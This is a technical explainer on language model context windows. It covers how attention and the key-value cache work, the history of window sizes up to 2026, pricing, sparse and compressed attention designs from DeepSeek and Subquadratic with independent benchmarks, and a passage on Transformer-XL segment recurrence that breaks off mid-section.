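# Long context windows in language models: how they work as working memory and how they affect behaviour

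## What a context window is and how it has grown

A language model's context window is the largest amount of text the model can take into account at once. Everything the model works from during a task has to fit inside it: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, tool results, and the model's own written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-1, released in 2018, had room for roughly 380 words, while the leading models of late 2026 have room for about 750,000. Writers often call the window the model's working memory, a comparison with human memory that is useful but limited.

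The size of a context window measures only how much text a model can take in. A developer can enlarge the window without improving how much of a long text the model can use or how it behaves as the text grows.

### Tokens, training and use

Language models read and write in tokens. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark. AI Central's *The Context Window*, a lay introduction, puts a token at about three-quarters of an English word, so a 1,000-word email is about 1,300 tokens and a 300-page book about 100,000. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates ten tokens per line of computer code.

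Developers train a model by running it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. They stay fixed when people later use the model, so it learns from a prompt only through the context, and the weights hold no record of the prompt after the session ends.

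Information can therefore sit in the weights, in the context, or in files outside the model. If a tenant asks a model about a deposit, the model's general knowledge of tenancy law comes from training and is spread across its weights, where nobody can look up a particular passage. The exact wording of the deposit clause is available only if the contract is in the context. If the contract is only on the tenant's computer, it has no effect on the answer until software copies the relevant passage into the window. A common way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a separate component picks out the passages most likely to answer the question. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, points out that a selection made for the questions someone expected will lack the material for a different one.

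### From prompt to answer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, usually dozens of them. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer changes that vector in two steps. The attention step mixes in information from other tokens. Then a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received, so the vector accumulates information from layer to layer. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those probabilities.

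Attention is the only place in the layer where one token can influence another. For every token the layer computes three further vectors, using matrices that it learned in training: a query, a key and a value. With the queries stacked as rows of a matrix Q, the keys in K and the values in V, the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, a score that is high when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, which gives each token a set of positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V yields a weighted average of the values. In models that write from left to right, a mask gives every later token a weight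 of zero, so each token draws only on itself and on what came before. A layer runs many such operations side by side, each with its own matrices; the usual name for one of them is a head.

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", with each word as one token, the model first processes all five tokens together, a stage that engineers call prefill. In an invented example of one attention head, d is 4 (real vectors are far longer), and the query for "is" has dot products of 0, 4, 0, 6 and 2 with the keys of the five words in order. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2, 0, 3 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of about 3% for "The", 23% for "capital", 3% for "of", 62% for "France" and 8% for "is". The vector at "is" therefore takes on mostly the value of "France", with a good share of "capital". After many layers of such mixing, the model gives "Paris" the highest probability of coming next.

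The software appends "Paris" to the text and runs the model again on the new token only. In each head, the model compares the query for "Paris" with six keys, its own and those of the five earlier tokens. The earlier keys have not changed, because the mask prevents a token from depending on later ones, so the software reuses them from the key-value cache. This cache stores one key and one value for each token in each layer and, in the simplest design, each head. The software discards old queries because they are not needed again. Each token of the answer adds an entry to the cache, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

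A long context needs a lot of memory for its cache. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted a calculation by the start-up Magic that holding the cache for one user of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with a context of 100 million tokens would take 638 of Nvidia's H100 processors. At 80 gigabytes of memory per processor, that is about half a megabyte per token. Magic was promoting a rival design and had an incentive to report a large number, but the published dimensions of the Llama model give the same result. The model has 126 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each 128 numbers long, at two bytes a number. A prompt of one million tokens would fill the memory of about seven such processors for one user. The number of comparisons grows faster than the cache, from 15 pairs in each head for five tokens to about 500 billion for a million tokens.

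### How far the comparison with human memory goes

Psychologists use "working memory" for the small store in which a person keeps the information needed during a task, such as the digits of a telephone number or a subtotal in mental arithmetic. A context does the same job for a model. Both have a limit, and some material must be dropped when it is exceeded.

Estimates of human working memory capacity range from about four to seven items, and a person who has read a page usually remembers its gist but not its wording. A context window can hold the exact text of hundreds of thousands of words. Human working memory also fades within seconds unless the person rehearses the material, whereas a token's key and value stay unchanged until software removes them. Text therefore disappears from the context abruptly, when the window is full and the software drops the oldest part or replaces it with a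 summary.

People also overwrite what they hold in memory, so someone who corrects a subtotal forgets the wrong one, more or less on purpose. An ordinary context only grows, so the mistake stays in it alongside the correction, and the model can attend to both. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* observes that models can give too much weight to earlier errors in a long conversation, so much that users prefer to start a new one.

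The comparison with human working memory fails most clearly because a person turns some of what passes through working memory into lasting knowledge, and a model with fixed weights does not. If the context has to hold that knowledge instead, even a million tokens looks small. Epoch AI estimated that a million tokens would hold about half an hour of recorded computer work, at two screenshots a second and 250 tokens a screenshot. Text is much more compact. By the same essay's rough count, a day of reading and silent thinking at work comes to about 100,000 tokens, so a million would cover ten days. That is much more than human working memory holds, but little compared with what an employee learns in a first year on the job.

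### From 512 tokens to a million

The context window doubled with each of OpenAI's early models. Rickard, in *The Context Length Observation*, lists 512 tokens for GPT-1, 1,024 for GPT-2, 2,048 for GPT-3 and 4,096 for GPT-3.5, then increases from 8,192 to 128,000 within the GPT-4 line. He described this as a doubling every year, but his first and last figures imply a 250-fold rise in five and a half years, or a doubling about every eight months.

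Competition between developers then drove further growth. Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, credits Anthropic with the first 100,000-token window from a leading laboratory, in 2023. OpenAI responded with GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, and Anthropic doubled its window to 200,000 tokens on 21 November. Google announced a one-million-token window for Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024 and a two-million-token window that May.

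Million-token windows then spread slowly. Epoch AI's table of models shows that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had them in April 2025, and Anthropic followed later that year with Claude Sonnet 4, as Willison noted at the time. AI Central's *The million token models* compresses this history by placing five leading models' move to a million tokens, including Llama 4 Maverick's, in a single quarter at the start of 2026. In early 2026, the flagship models caught up with the cheaper models in their families. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* describes the February release as the first Opus model with a window of that size, then still in beta, and Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced the full release. The figure for GPT-5.4 first appeared in the press, when The Decoder's *GPT-5.4 reportedly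 brings a million-token context window and an extreme reasoning mode* relayed a report in The Information that the window would grow to a million tokens from GPT-5.2's 400,000. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released two open models with million-token windows in April, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The number has stayed at a million tokens since. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Announcements*), and The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* reports that it has a million-token window. A chart on the website of Subquadratic, a start-up that sells a model with a longer window, lists five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a million tokens each.

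| Date | Model | Window (tokens) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 (OpenAI) | 512 | Rickard |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1,024 | Rickard |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2,048 | Rickard |
| Early 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8,192 | AI Central |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 100,000 | Epoch AI |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 128,000 | Latent Space |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 200,000 | Latent Space |
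| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 1,000,000; later 2,000,000 | Latent Space |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10,000,000 (claimed) | Epoch AI |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 | Anthropic, the developer |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1,000,000 | AI Central |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Flash (DeepSeek) | 1,000,000 | Hugging Face |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 | The News International |
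| On sale in December 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Terra 6.1, Gemini Hydrogen | 1,000,000 | Subquadratic, a competitor |

Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate, the best known, is that the longest windows grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval from tenfold to fiftyfold. Epoch collected the window sizes of 123 models from the tracking site Artificial Analysis, kept those that ranked among the ten longest on the day of their release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their length. The data end in June 2025, and the trend has not continued since. At thirtyfold a year, Google's million tokens of February 2024 would have become 900 million two years later, and even at tenfold they would have become 100 million. The leading models of December 2026 still have a million. The longest windows on offer have not kept up with the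 trend either. Llama 4 Scout's claimed window of ten million tokens dates from April 2025, and the largest claims of 2026 are barely above it.

### Why most developers stopped there, and what a long prompt costs

The usual explanation for the common ceiling on context windows is that doubling the text quadruples the comparisons attention has to make. An article from The New Stack, reposted by SoylentNews, names this as a major reason. Longer windows also need more memory for the cache. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind chose not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of ten million tokens because it cost too much to run. That suggests the limit is more commercial than technical. Google has since reduced its window from two million tokens in Gemini 2.0 Pro to one million in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

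Demand may matter as much. Alex Whedon, Subquadratic's chief executive, told Dotson that the enterprises his company works with typically keep their inputs to 100,000 or 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. Whedon wants them to send more, so he has no obvious motive to understate the figure, though it covers only firms that talk to his company. If accuracy falls well before the window is full, as many users find, a developer gains little by advertising two million. None of this explains why developers chose one million in particular. They probably did so partly because it is a round number and rivals had already matched it.

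Developers charge by the token, less for input than for output, and some have charged more for long prompts. Opus 4.6 launched in February 2026 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but The Decoder reported that the rates rose to $10 and $37.50 for prompts over 200,000 tokens. Anthropic dropped the surcharge on 13 March, which cut the cost of reading a 900,000-token prompt from $9.00 to $4.50. Willison contrasted this with Google and OpenAI, which at the time charged more above 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and above 272,000 for GPT-5.4. In November Anthropic set the price of Fable 5.2 at $8 for input and $40 for output, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

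A flat price does not prove that the underlying cost is flat. In *A brief history of KV cache compression developments*, Alderson suspects that designs with smaller caches made the flat price possible. He points to open models that keep a full cache in only a minority of their layers. He presumes this about Anthropic's models, whose internal design is not public.

Agents send the same growing history back to the model at every step, so they depend on another discount. Because earlier keys and values do not change when text is added after them, a provider can save the cache for the unchanged start of a prompt and reuse it on the next call. Subquadratic's price comparison lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2.00 per million fresh input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones. At those prices, a hundred calls with a 500,000-token history would cost about $100 in input without caching, and about $6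 if every call after the first could use the cache. If a single word near the start of the history changes, everything after it must be processed again at the full price.

### The claims of 4 to 12 million tokens

A claim about window size can mean that a system accepts that many tokens, which any customer with access can check by sending them. It can also mean that the model uses them sensibly, but there is little evidence of this for very long windows. Llama 4 Scout, for example, has a claimed window of ten million tokens, but AI Central notes that independent tests suggest its recall degrades past one million.

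*Introducing SubQ* (Dangel, 2026) announced Subquadratic's first model in May as a way to avoid the quadratic growth in attention's computation as text gets longer. The model uses a form of sparse attention. For each token, it selects a limited set of earlier positions by their content and computes attention over only those. Earlier systems worked similarly, but DeepSeek's, for one, still scores every query against every key to make the selection. Subquadratic claims that the computation for its selection step also grows only in proportion to the length of the text. At launch, the company offered a 12-million-token window and reported 92.1% on a test of finding a planted passage at that length, as relayed by SoylentNews.

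Subquadratic's second model, Savant, came out on 2 December 2026 with a context window of 4 million tokens. Whedon told Dotson that customers needed time to get used to so much room, and that the company wanted their feedback before going further. All the evidence for the 4 million figure is company-reported, in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). Savant scored 92.6% at full length on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks in finding and aggregating information, but the same table has no RULER result at 4 million tokens for any competitor to compare it with. The company also reports that the first word of an answer takes 10.28 seconds to appear at one million tokens and 45.00 seconds at 4 million. Four times the text therefore takes 4.4 times as long, which is close to what a method should show if its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.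 If quadratic attention dominated, it would take nearer sixteen times as long. The timings, if they are right, support the claim about speed, but they don't show how much the model overlooks when it skips most of the positions.

Other young companies have announced windows of ten million tokens. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reported in July on Protea, a group of models whose window, Refiant says, is among the largest ever open to the public. In October the start-up Mirendil followed with Fern 0.1, a model for coding agents that it trained from scratch. 杨 (2026), in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*, reports the company's estimate that ten million tokens can hold 23 megabytes of code, or nearly 500,000 lines. That is about 20 tokens a line, twice Epoch AI's rule of thumb, so the estimate of how much code fits is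 not inflated. Mirendil said that it had used RULER to confirm that the long window basically works and that it would publish full results later. At the time of the announcement, developers could only apply for early access to Fern.

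## What a long context costs and how attention is made cheaper

As a text gets longer, a model needs more computation for each token and more memory for the key-value cache. Engineers can reduce these demands by organising the same calculation better, storing smaller keys and values, or letting each token skip most of the text. Only skipping can change how fast the computation grows with length, but it is also the method that can make a model miss something.

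### The two costs worked through

I use Meta's Llama 3 70B as the example here because Meta published its dimensions. The model has about 70 billion weights in 80 layers, and each token's vector is 8,192 numbers long. Every layer has 64 query heads, which share eight key heads and eight value heads, and each head works with vectors of 128 numbers. Meta built the model for texts far shorter than a million tokens, so the figures below for the longest contexts show what a model of this shape would require.

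In each head, a token at position n needs a dot product with n keys. A dot product of two 128-number vectors takes about 2 × 128 operations, a multiplication and an addition for each pair of numbers. The 64 heads together therefore need 2 × 8,192 × n operations, and the weighted average of the values takes the same again. Over 80 layers this comes to

attention operations for one token ≈ 4 × n × 8,192 × 80 ≈ 2.6 million × n

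The rest of the model takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion per token, regardless of the token's position. Beyond about position 53,000, attention takes more operations per token than the rest of the model.

For the cache, each token needs a key and a value in each of 80 layers and eight heads, with 128 numbers in each vector and two bytes per number:

cache per token = 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

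| Position in the text | Attention operations for that token | Operations in the rest of the model | Cache so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 21 billion | 140 billion | 2.6 GB |
| 53,000 | 139 billion | 140 billion | 17 GB |
| 128,000 | 336 billion | 140 billion | 42 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 2,621 billion | 140 billion | 328 GB |

Attention over a whole prompt of N tokens takes about 1.3 million × N² operations, summed across all positions. A million-token prompt therefore needs 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations for attention and a tenth as many for everything else. One H100 processor running at 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its peak, would take an hour to read it. A two-million-token prompt would take 3.8 times as long.

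The cache matters most when the model writes its answer. For every new token, the hardware has to fetch the entire cache from memory. Eight H100s reading in parallel take about 12 milliseconds to fetch 328 GB, but less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic for that token. Memory bandwidth therefore limits how fast the model writes, although computation limits how fast it reads a long prompt. Memory capacity also limits how many people one machine can serve, because each user needs a separate cache, even though all users share the 140 GB of weights.

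### Computing the same attention more efficiently

Early attention software stored a full table of scores, one for every pair of tokens. At a million tokens, that table has a trillion entries and takes up two terabytes for each head in each layer. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, avoids storing this table. A graphics processor has a large main memory and a much smaller, much faster one on the chip. FlashAttention loads one block of queries and one block of keys and values into the fast memory, computes their scores, adds the results to running totals and discards the scores.

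Each softmax weight is a share of its row's total, which is unknown until the last key has arrived, so the software postpones the division until then. In the example from the previous section, the query for "is" had scores of 0, 2, 0, 3 and 1 against the five words of "The capital of France is". Suppose the first three keys arrive in one block and the other two in the next. After the first block, the running total of e raised to each score is 1 + 7.4 + 1 = 9.4. The second block adds 20.1 + 2.7, which makes 32.2. "France" supplied 20.1 of that, so its weight is 62%, as before. The software also keeps a running sum of the values, each weighted by e raised to its score, and divides once at the end. It subtracts the largest score so far from each score only to keep the numbers in a range the hardware can handle.

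*SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, a paper from Subquadratic by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, describes FlashAttention as the standard way to compute dense attention, in which each token attends to all earlier ones. FlashAttention's working memory grows in proportion to the context length instead of its square, and it runs much faster because it moves less data. It performs the same number of operations, so computation still grows with the square of the context length.

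A million tokens may still be too many for one processor. Ring Attention, which Hao Liu, Matei Zaharia and Pieter Abbeel published in 2023, divides the text among several. With eight processors, each holds the queries, keys and values of 125,000 tokens. Each computes attention between its own queries and keys, passes its keys and values to the next processor in the ring, and receives another block from the previous one. After seven passes, each processor can compare its queries with every key, and the running totals give the same result as a single machine would. If the blocks are large enough, the transfers happen during the computation and add almost no time. Memory per processor falls eightfold, while the total computation is unchanged. Ramirez and colleagues used Ring Attention only for their longest training runs, above two million tokens.

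### Storing smaller keys and values

In the original transformer, every query head had its own key head and value head. In 2019, Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all query heads share a single pair of key and value heads. This greatly shrinks the cache but reduces quality somewhat. Llama 3 uses a compromise called grouped-query attention, which Ainslie and colleagues introduced in 2023. Eight query heads share each pair, so the cache is an eighth of its original size. The number of attention operations stays the same because every query head still computes its own scores.

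DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced in 2024, computes and stores one short vector, the latent, for each token in each layer. Multiplying the latent by learned matrices would give back a separate key and value for every head, but the software doesn't have to do this for each stored token. It can transform the query once instead, because the dot product of a transformed query with the latent equals the dot product of the original query with the rebuilt key. In DeepSeek-V3 the latent has 512 numbers, and a further 64 carry the token's position, which this shortcut cannot handle.

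For an 80-layer model with heads of 128 numbers, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Numbers stored per token in each layer | Cache at a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 key heads and 64 value heads | 16,384 | 2,621 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 pairs | 2,048 | 328 GB |
| Latent attention, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 576 | 92 GB |
| Multi-query attention, 1 pair | 256 | 41 GB |

Unlike FlashAttention, these designs change the model itself, so a developer has to train the model with them. They mainly help when the model is generating text. Ramirez and colleagues point out that latent attention doesn't reduce the quadratic work of reading a long prompt.

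### Sliding windows and attention sinks

The simplest form of sparse attention is a sliding window, in which each token attends to only the most recent ones. With a window of 4,096 tokens, the Llama-shaped model would do the same amount of work per token at position one million as at position 4,096, and its cache would stop growing at 1.3 GB. (Linear attention and state-space layers also keep memory constant, by folding the whole past into a summary of fixed size.)

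Older text can still have an indirect influence. A token in the second layer can draw on a token 4,096 positions back, which in the first layer drew on tokens 4,096 positions before that. But each layer mixes in other information, so an exact detail, such as an account number, may be lost over a long distance. Google's Gemma models use sliding windows in some of their layers. Ramirez and colleagues write that sparse attention with such fixed patterns has failed on long-context retrieval tests such as RULER.

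Sliding windows also caused an unexpected failure. Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 2 13B on long books with a cache of only the latest 1,024 tokens. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, rose above 5,000, so the output was useless. When they kept the first four tokens of the text along with the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.4. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.6, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

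The cause is softmax, which forces the weights in each head to add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant. During training, models learn to put the unneeded weight on the first tokens, which every later token can attend to, and to give those tokens values that contribute very little. Xiao and colleagues named these first tokens attention sinks. If a head gives the first token a score of 8 and each of 100 recent tokens a score of 0, the first token takes 97% of the weight and the head adds almost nothing to the result. If the software drops the first token, the head spreads all its weight over the 100 irrelevant tokens, which adds noise that carries into every later layer.

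Keeping the first few tokens cures the breakdown but does not bring back the text that has left the window. A developer can also build the sink into the formula. In DeepSeek's V4 report, each head has a learned number z′ that enters only the denominator:

weight of token j = exp(z_j) / (Σ exp(z_k) + exp(z′))

Here z_j is the score of token j. When z′ is much larger than all the scores, the weights add up to almost zero, so the head needs no real token as a sink.

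### DeepSeek's sparse designs

A fixed attention pattern can miss the relevant passage because it ignores what the text says. DeepSeek's designs choose positions by their content, so the model has to search the text before it applies attention.

Native Sparse Attention, from early 2025, combines three kinds of attention. Each query attends to summaries of short overlapping blocks that cover the whole text, to every token in the regions whose summaries score highest, and to the most recent tokens. Learned gates mix the three results. With the settings DeepSeek published, a query at position 65,536 attends to 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones. The total of 5,632 entries is 11.6 times fewer than with dense attention. The model has this structure from the start of training, so it learns to work with it. The number of summaries still grows with the text, to about 62,500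 at a million tokens.

Its successor, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, first appeared in the model V3.2-Exp. Ramirez and colleagues treat the two as one design, but the newer one selects individual tokens and has a separate component for the search, the lightning indexer. DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the choices of dense attention. It works in four steps:

1. The indexer computes one short key for each token and stores it.
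2. For a new token, it computes several short queries and a weight for each of them.
3. It scores every earlier token s for the new token t as I(t, s) = Σ w(t, h) × ReLU(q(t, h) · k(s)), where the sum runs over the indexer's heads h and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.
4. The layer picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and ordinary attention reads only those.

Step 4 takes the same amount of computation at any length beyond 2,048 tokens. Step 3 still grows with the text, so the selection is quadratic, as SoylentNews noted, though each comparison takes less computation. Based on DeepSeek's published dimensions, while V3.2 writes an answer, dense attention would need about 279,000 operations per layer for each earlier token, and the indexer needs about 16,000. At a million tokens, that makes 279 billion operations for dense attention, against 16 billion for the indexer and 0.6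 billion for reading the chosen tokens. As the text gets longer, the saving approaches a limit of about seventeenfold.

Ramirez and colleagues estimate that the indexer uses more compute than the attention it supports once the context exceeds about 52,000 tokens. They work for a competitor, but the figure is reasonable. The threshold is about 35,000 tokens if all operations count equally, and about 70,000 if the indexer's low-precision operations count as half.

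The overall saving is smaller, because the rest of the model needs as much computation as before. A LessWrong forum post, *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention*, estimates that at 128,000 tokens the cost falls about threefold per prompt token and sevenfold per output token. It adds that the cache does not shrink, because any token might be chosen later and the system has to keep them all. According to Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?*, DeepSeek reported little loss of quality and roughly halved its prices. The price cut is at least consistent with a real saving.

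DeepSeek-V4 compresses the cache along the length of the text, alternating two kinds of layer. Compressed Sparse Attention merges every m tokens into one entry, and an indexer then picks the best entries for each query. Each merged entry is a weighted average, with separate learned weights for each number in the vector, and neighbouring blocks overlap so that a phrase on the boundary is not split. Heavily Compressed Attention merges far more tokens into each entry and skips the selection, so each query attends to all the entries. A query cannot attend to a compressed block until the block is complete, so every layer also keeps a short sliding window of uncompressed recent tokens.

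According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models, has 21 layers that pick 512 entries per query and 20 layers that read a cache with one entry for every 128 tokens. For a million tokens, each of these heavily compressed layers has about 7,800 entries. Those entries are unlikely to preserve an exact number from the middle of the text, so the model has to find it through the layers that pick entries.

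DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. Part of the gain comes from storing most numbers in one byte instead of two. DeepSeek also estimates that V4's cache is about 2% of the size needed by a model that uses grouped-query attention with eight pairs of heads and vectors of 128 numbers. The Llama-shaped model has those settings, so the same proportion would reduce its cache from 328 GB to under 7 GB.

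These are the largest reductions that any major developer has documented in this detail, but they are only constant-factor reductions. In both kinds of layer, each query still has to score more entries as the text grows. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* explores limiting this growth by having the model specify which parts of the context it needs, so that the indexer scans only those.

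It is less clear how much accuracy V4 gives up. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro did better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens of context. This shows that a heavily compressed model can be competitive, but not how much accuracy the compression loses, because the two models also differ in training data, size and other respects. A method that works on already trained models allows a cleaner comparison, because the same weights can run with and without it. *QuoKA* (Jones et al., 2026) speeds up the reading of prompts by keeping a few representative queries and selecting the keys that match them best. The method used 88% fewer key-value pairs and cut the wait for the first word to a third, with accuracy close to the original on four sets of tests, including RULER. There could still be rare but serious misses, which averages of this kind tend to hide.

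### Subquadratic's claim of linear selection

Selection can avoid comparing every query with every key by grouping the keys beforehand. For example, software can sort a million keys into 1,000 groups, compare a query with one representative of each group, and then score only the tokens in the ten best groups. This takes 11,000 comparisons per query instead of a million, but it can miss the one key that matters if the representative of that key's group looks irrelevant. *Superlinear Multi-Step Attention* (2026) notes that selection can remain quadratic if it needs exact scores, and that approximate or hierarchical indexes need less computation but introduce further assumptions.

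Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved in 2023 that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no method can closely approximate dense attention for every input in much less than quadratic time, unless the numbers in the queries and keys stay small. A linear-time method must therefore approximate dense attention poorly on some inputs. Whether those inputs occur in real documents has to be tested.

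Ramirez and colleagues treat the mechanism of Subquadratic's method (SSA) as outside the scope of their report, so outsiders cannot use the report to check the claim that selection scales linearly with context length. They report that SSA uses 8 times fewer attention operations than dense attention at 128,000 tokens and 64.5 times fewer at a million, and that it attends to 0.13% of token pairs at 12 million. All three figures fit a fixed budget of about 16,000 positions per query. A fixed budget makes the attention step linear, as DeepSeek's budget of 2,048 tokens does. It remains unclear how SSA finds the right 16,000 positions without searching the whole text.

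The best outside evidence comes from Appen, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models. The Next Web reported in *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* that Subquadratic asked Appen to run the tests after sceptical reactions to its launch. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026) timed SSA against FlashAttention-2 on Nvidia's B200 processor in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*.

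| Length | Time for FlashAttention-2, relative to 128K | Time for SSA, relative to 128K |
|---|---|---|
| 256K | 3.94 | 1.97 |
| 512K | 16.34 | 3.93 |
| 1M | 66.55 | 7.95 |

SSA took 7.95 times as long to process eight times as much text. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh describe the timings as end-to-end, so they should include the selection step. If they do, SSA is very unlikely to use a selection step like DeepSeek's, because the indexer would account for nearly all the attention operations at a million tokens and the time would have risen much faster. The figures do not rule out a small quadratic part. Fixed start-up time could mask a quadratic step that took 3% of the time at a million tokens, and at 12 million that step would take about a quarter.

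In the same test, SSA was 56 times faster than FlashAttention-2 at a million tokens, taking 381 milliseconds against 21.4 seconds. That ratio overstates SSA's advantage because FlashAttention-2 dates from 2023 and reached only about a fifth of the B200's peak speed in this test. A fourth version of FlashAttention, designed for newer hardware, had been out since March. A faster baseline would reduce the ratio without changing the pattern of growth.

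Appen had access only to Subquadratic's programming interface, not to the model's weights, according to Appen's summary of the test. A customer with that kind of access can time answers but cannot normally profile a single attention routine on a chosen processor, and the summary does not explain how Appen did so.

A selector that always picked the latest 16,000 tokens would also be linear, so the model has to be tested on whether it finds the relevant text as well as on speed. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh ran RULER at 128,000 tokens, and the model found a single planted passage every time. In the harder versions, which they describe as having two, four and eight keys, accuracy was 96%, 83% and 68%. They attribute the decline to the test, which they say is hard for all designs. They may be right, but the summary gives no scores for the same model with dense attention, so readers can't tell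 how much of the loss comes from skipping text. The comparison should be feasible, because Subquadratic built its model by replacing the attention in an existing open model. At up to a million tokens, the model scored 86.2% on a test with eight passages to retrieve, which shows that the selection reaches well beyond recent text.

A second Appen test, in June, covered much longer inputs. Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026), in *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval*, report that Subquadratic's small model found one planted fact in all 50 trials at both one and two million tokens. At 6 and 12 million tokens, they tested what they call a nano variant, which succeeded in 49 of 50 trials (98%). Ramirez and colleagues attribute that 98% to SubQ-1.1-Small itself. The task is the easiest one for a selector, because the planted fact carries a unique identifier that resembles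 nothing else in the text. Success at it is weak evidence that a model can find passages whose relevance only becomes apparent in combination with others.

Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Next Web that Subquadratic may have built something real and useful, but that the public evidence did not yet show it had solved the quadratic bottleneck. Verdict likewise called the claim of linear selection unverified. Appen's timings make near-linear growth up to a million tokens more likely than not, but they are much weaker evidence that SSA selects as well as dense attention would. Savant runs on a newer version of SSA, for which Subquadratic reports 575 times fewer operations per attention layer than dense attention at 4 million tokens. Both of Appen's tests predate that version.

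## Segment recurrence and other fixed-size memories

A transformer trained on separate segments of text cannot pass information from one segment to the next. In the late 2010s, developers usually cut long texts into segments of a few hundred characters or words and trained the model on each one alone. If one segment of a novel introduced a character's brother and the next called him "he", the model could not work out who "he" was. The cuts also fell in the middle of sentences, so the model had to predict the first words of every segment with almost no context.

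In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) proposed segment recurrence as a remedy. Their model still processes text one segment at a time, but it reuses its internal states from the previous segment as extra context. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) classifies this separately from sparse attention because attention within the available stretch stays dense. Later designs stored the past in less and less space, and some eventually used a memory whose size does not depend on the length of the text.

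### Transformer-XL step by step

A hidden state is a token's vector as it leaves a layer. Let H(n, s) be the hidden states of segment s after layer n, with one row per token, and let H(0, s) be the vectors that enter the first layer. To process segment s + 1, each layer n does the following:

1. It takes the stored states H(n−1, s) of the previous segment and places the new segment's states H(n−1, s+1) after them.
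2. It computes keys and values from the joined set.
3. It computes queries from the new segment only.
4. It runs attention and the feed-forward network as usual. The software stores the result, H(n, s+1), for the next segment.

In symbols:

E = [SG(H(n−1, s)) ; H(n−1, s+1)]

Q = H(n−1, s+1) W_Q,  K = E W_K,  V = E W_V

H(n, s+1) = Layer(Q, K, V)

SG stands for stop-gradient. Training improves the weights by tracing each prediction error back through the calculation that led to it, and the stop-gradient ends that trace at the border between segments. Without it, the trace would continue through every earlier segment, and the software would have to store all their intermediate results.

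With segments of four tokens, the second segment has four queries and eight keys. The first segment's tokens need no queries because the model has already processed them. The key-value cache of a present-day model works on the same principle, but Transformer-XL stores the states before it turns them into keys and values, and it uses them during training as well as when generating text. Dai and colleagues stored one segment's length of states during training and several times that during tests.

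Reusing old states makes token positions ambiguous. Transformers of that period added to each token's vector a code for its position in the segment. In the blog post *Transformer-XL*, Yang and Le (2019) give the example of two four-token segments, whose joined positions would be 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3. Two tokens then have position 2, and the model cannot determine which is nearer.

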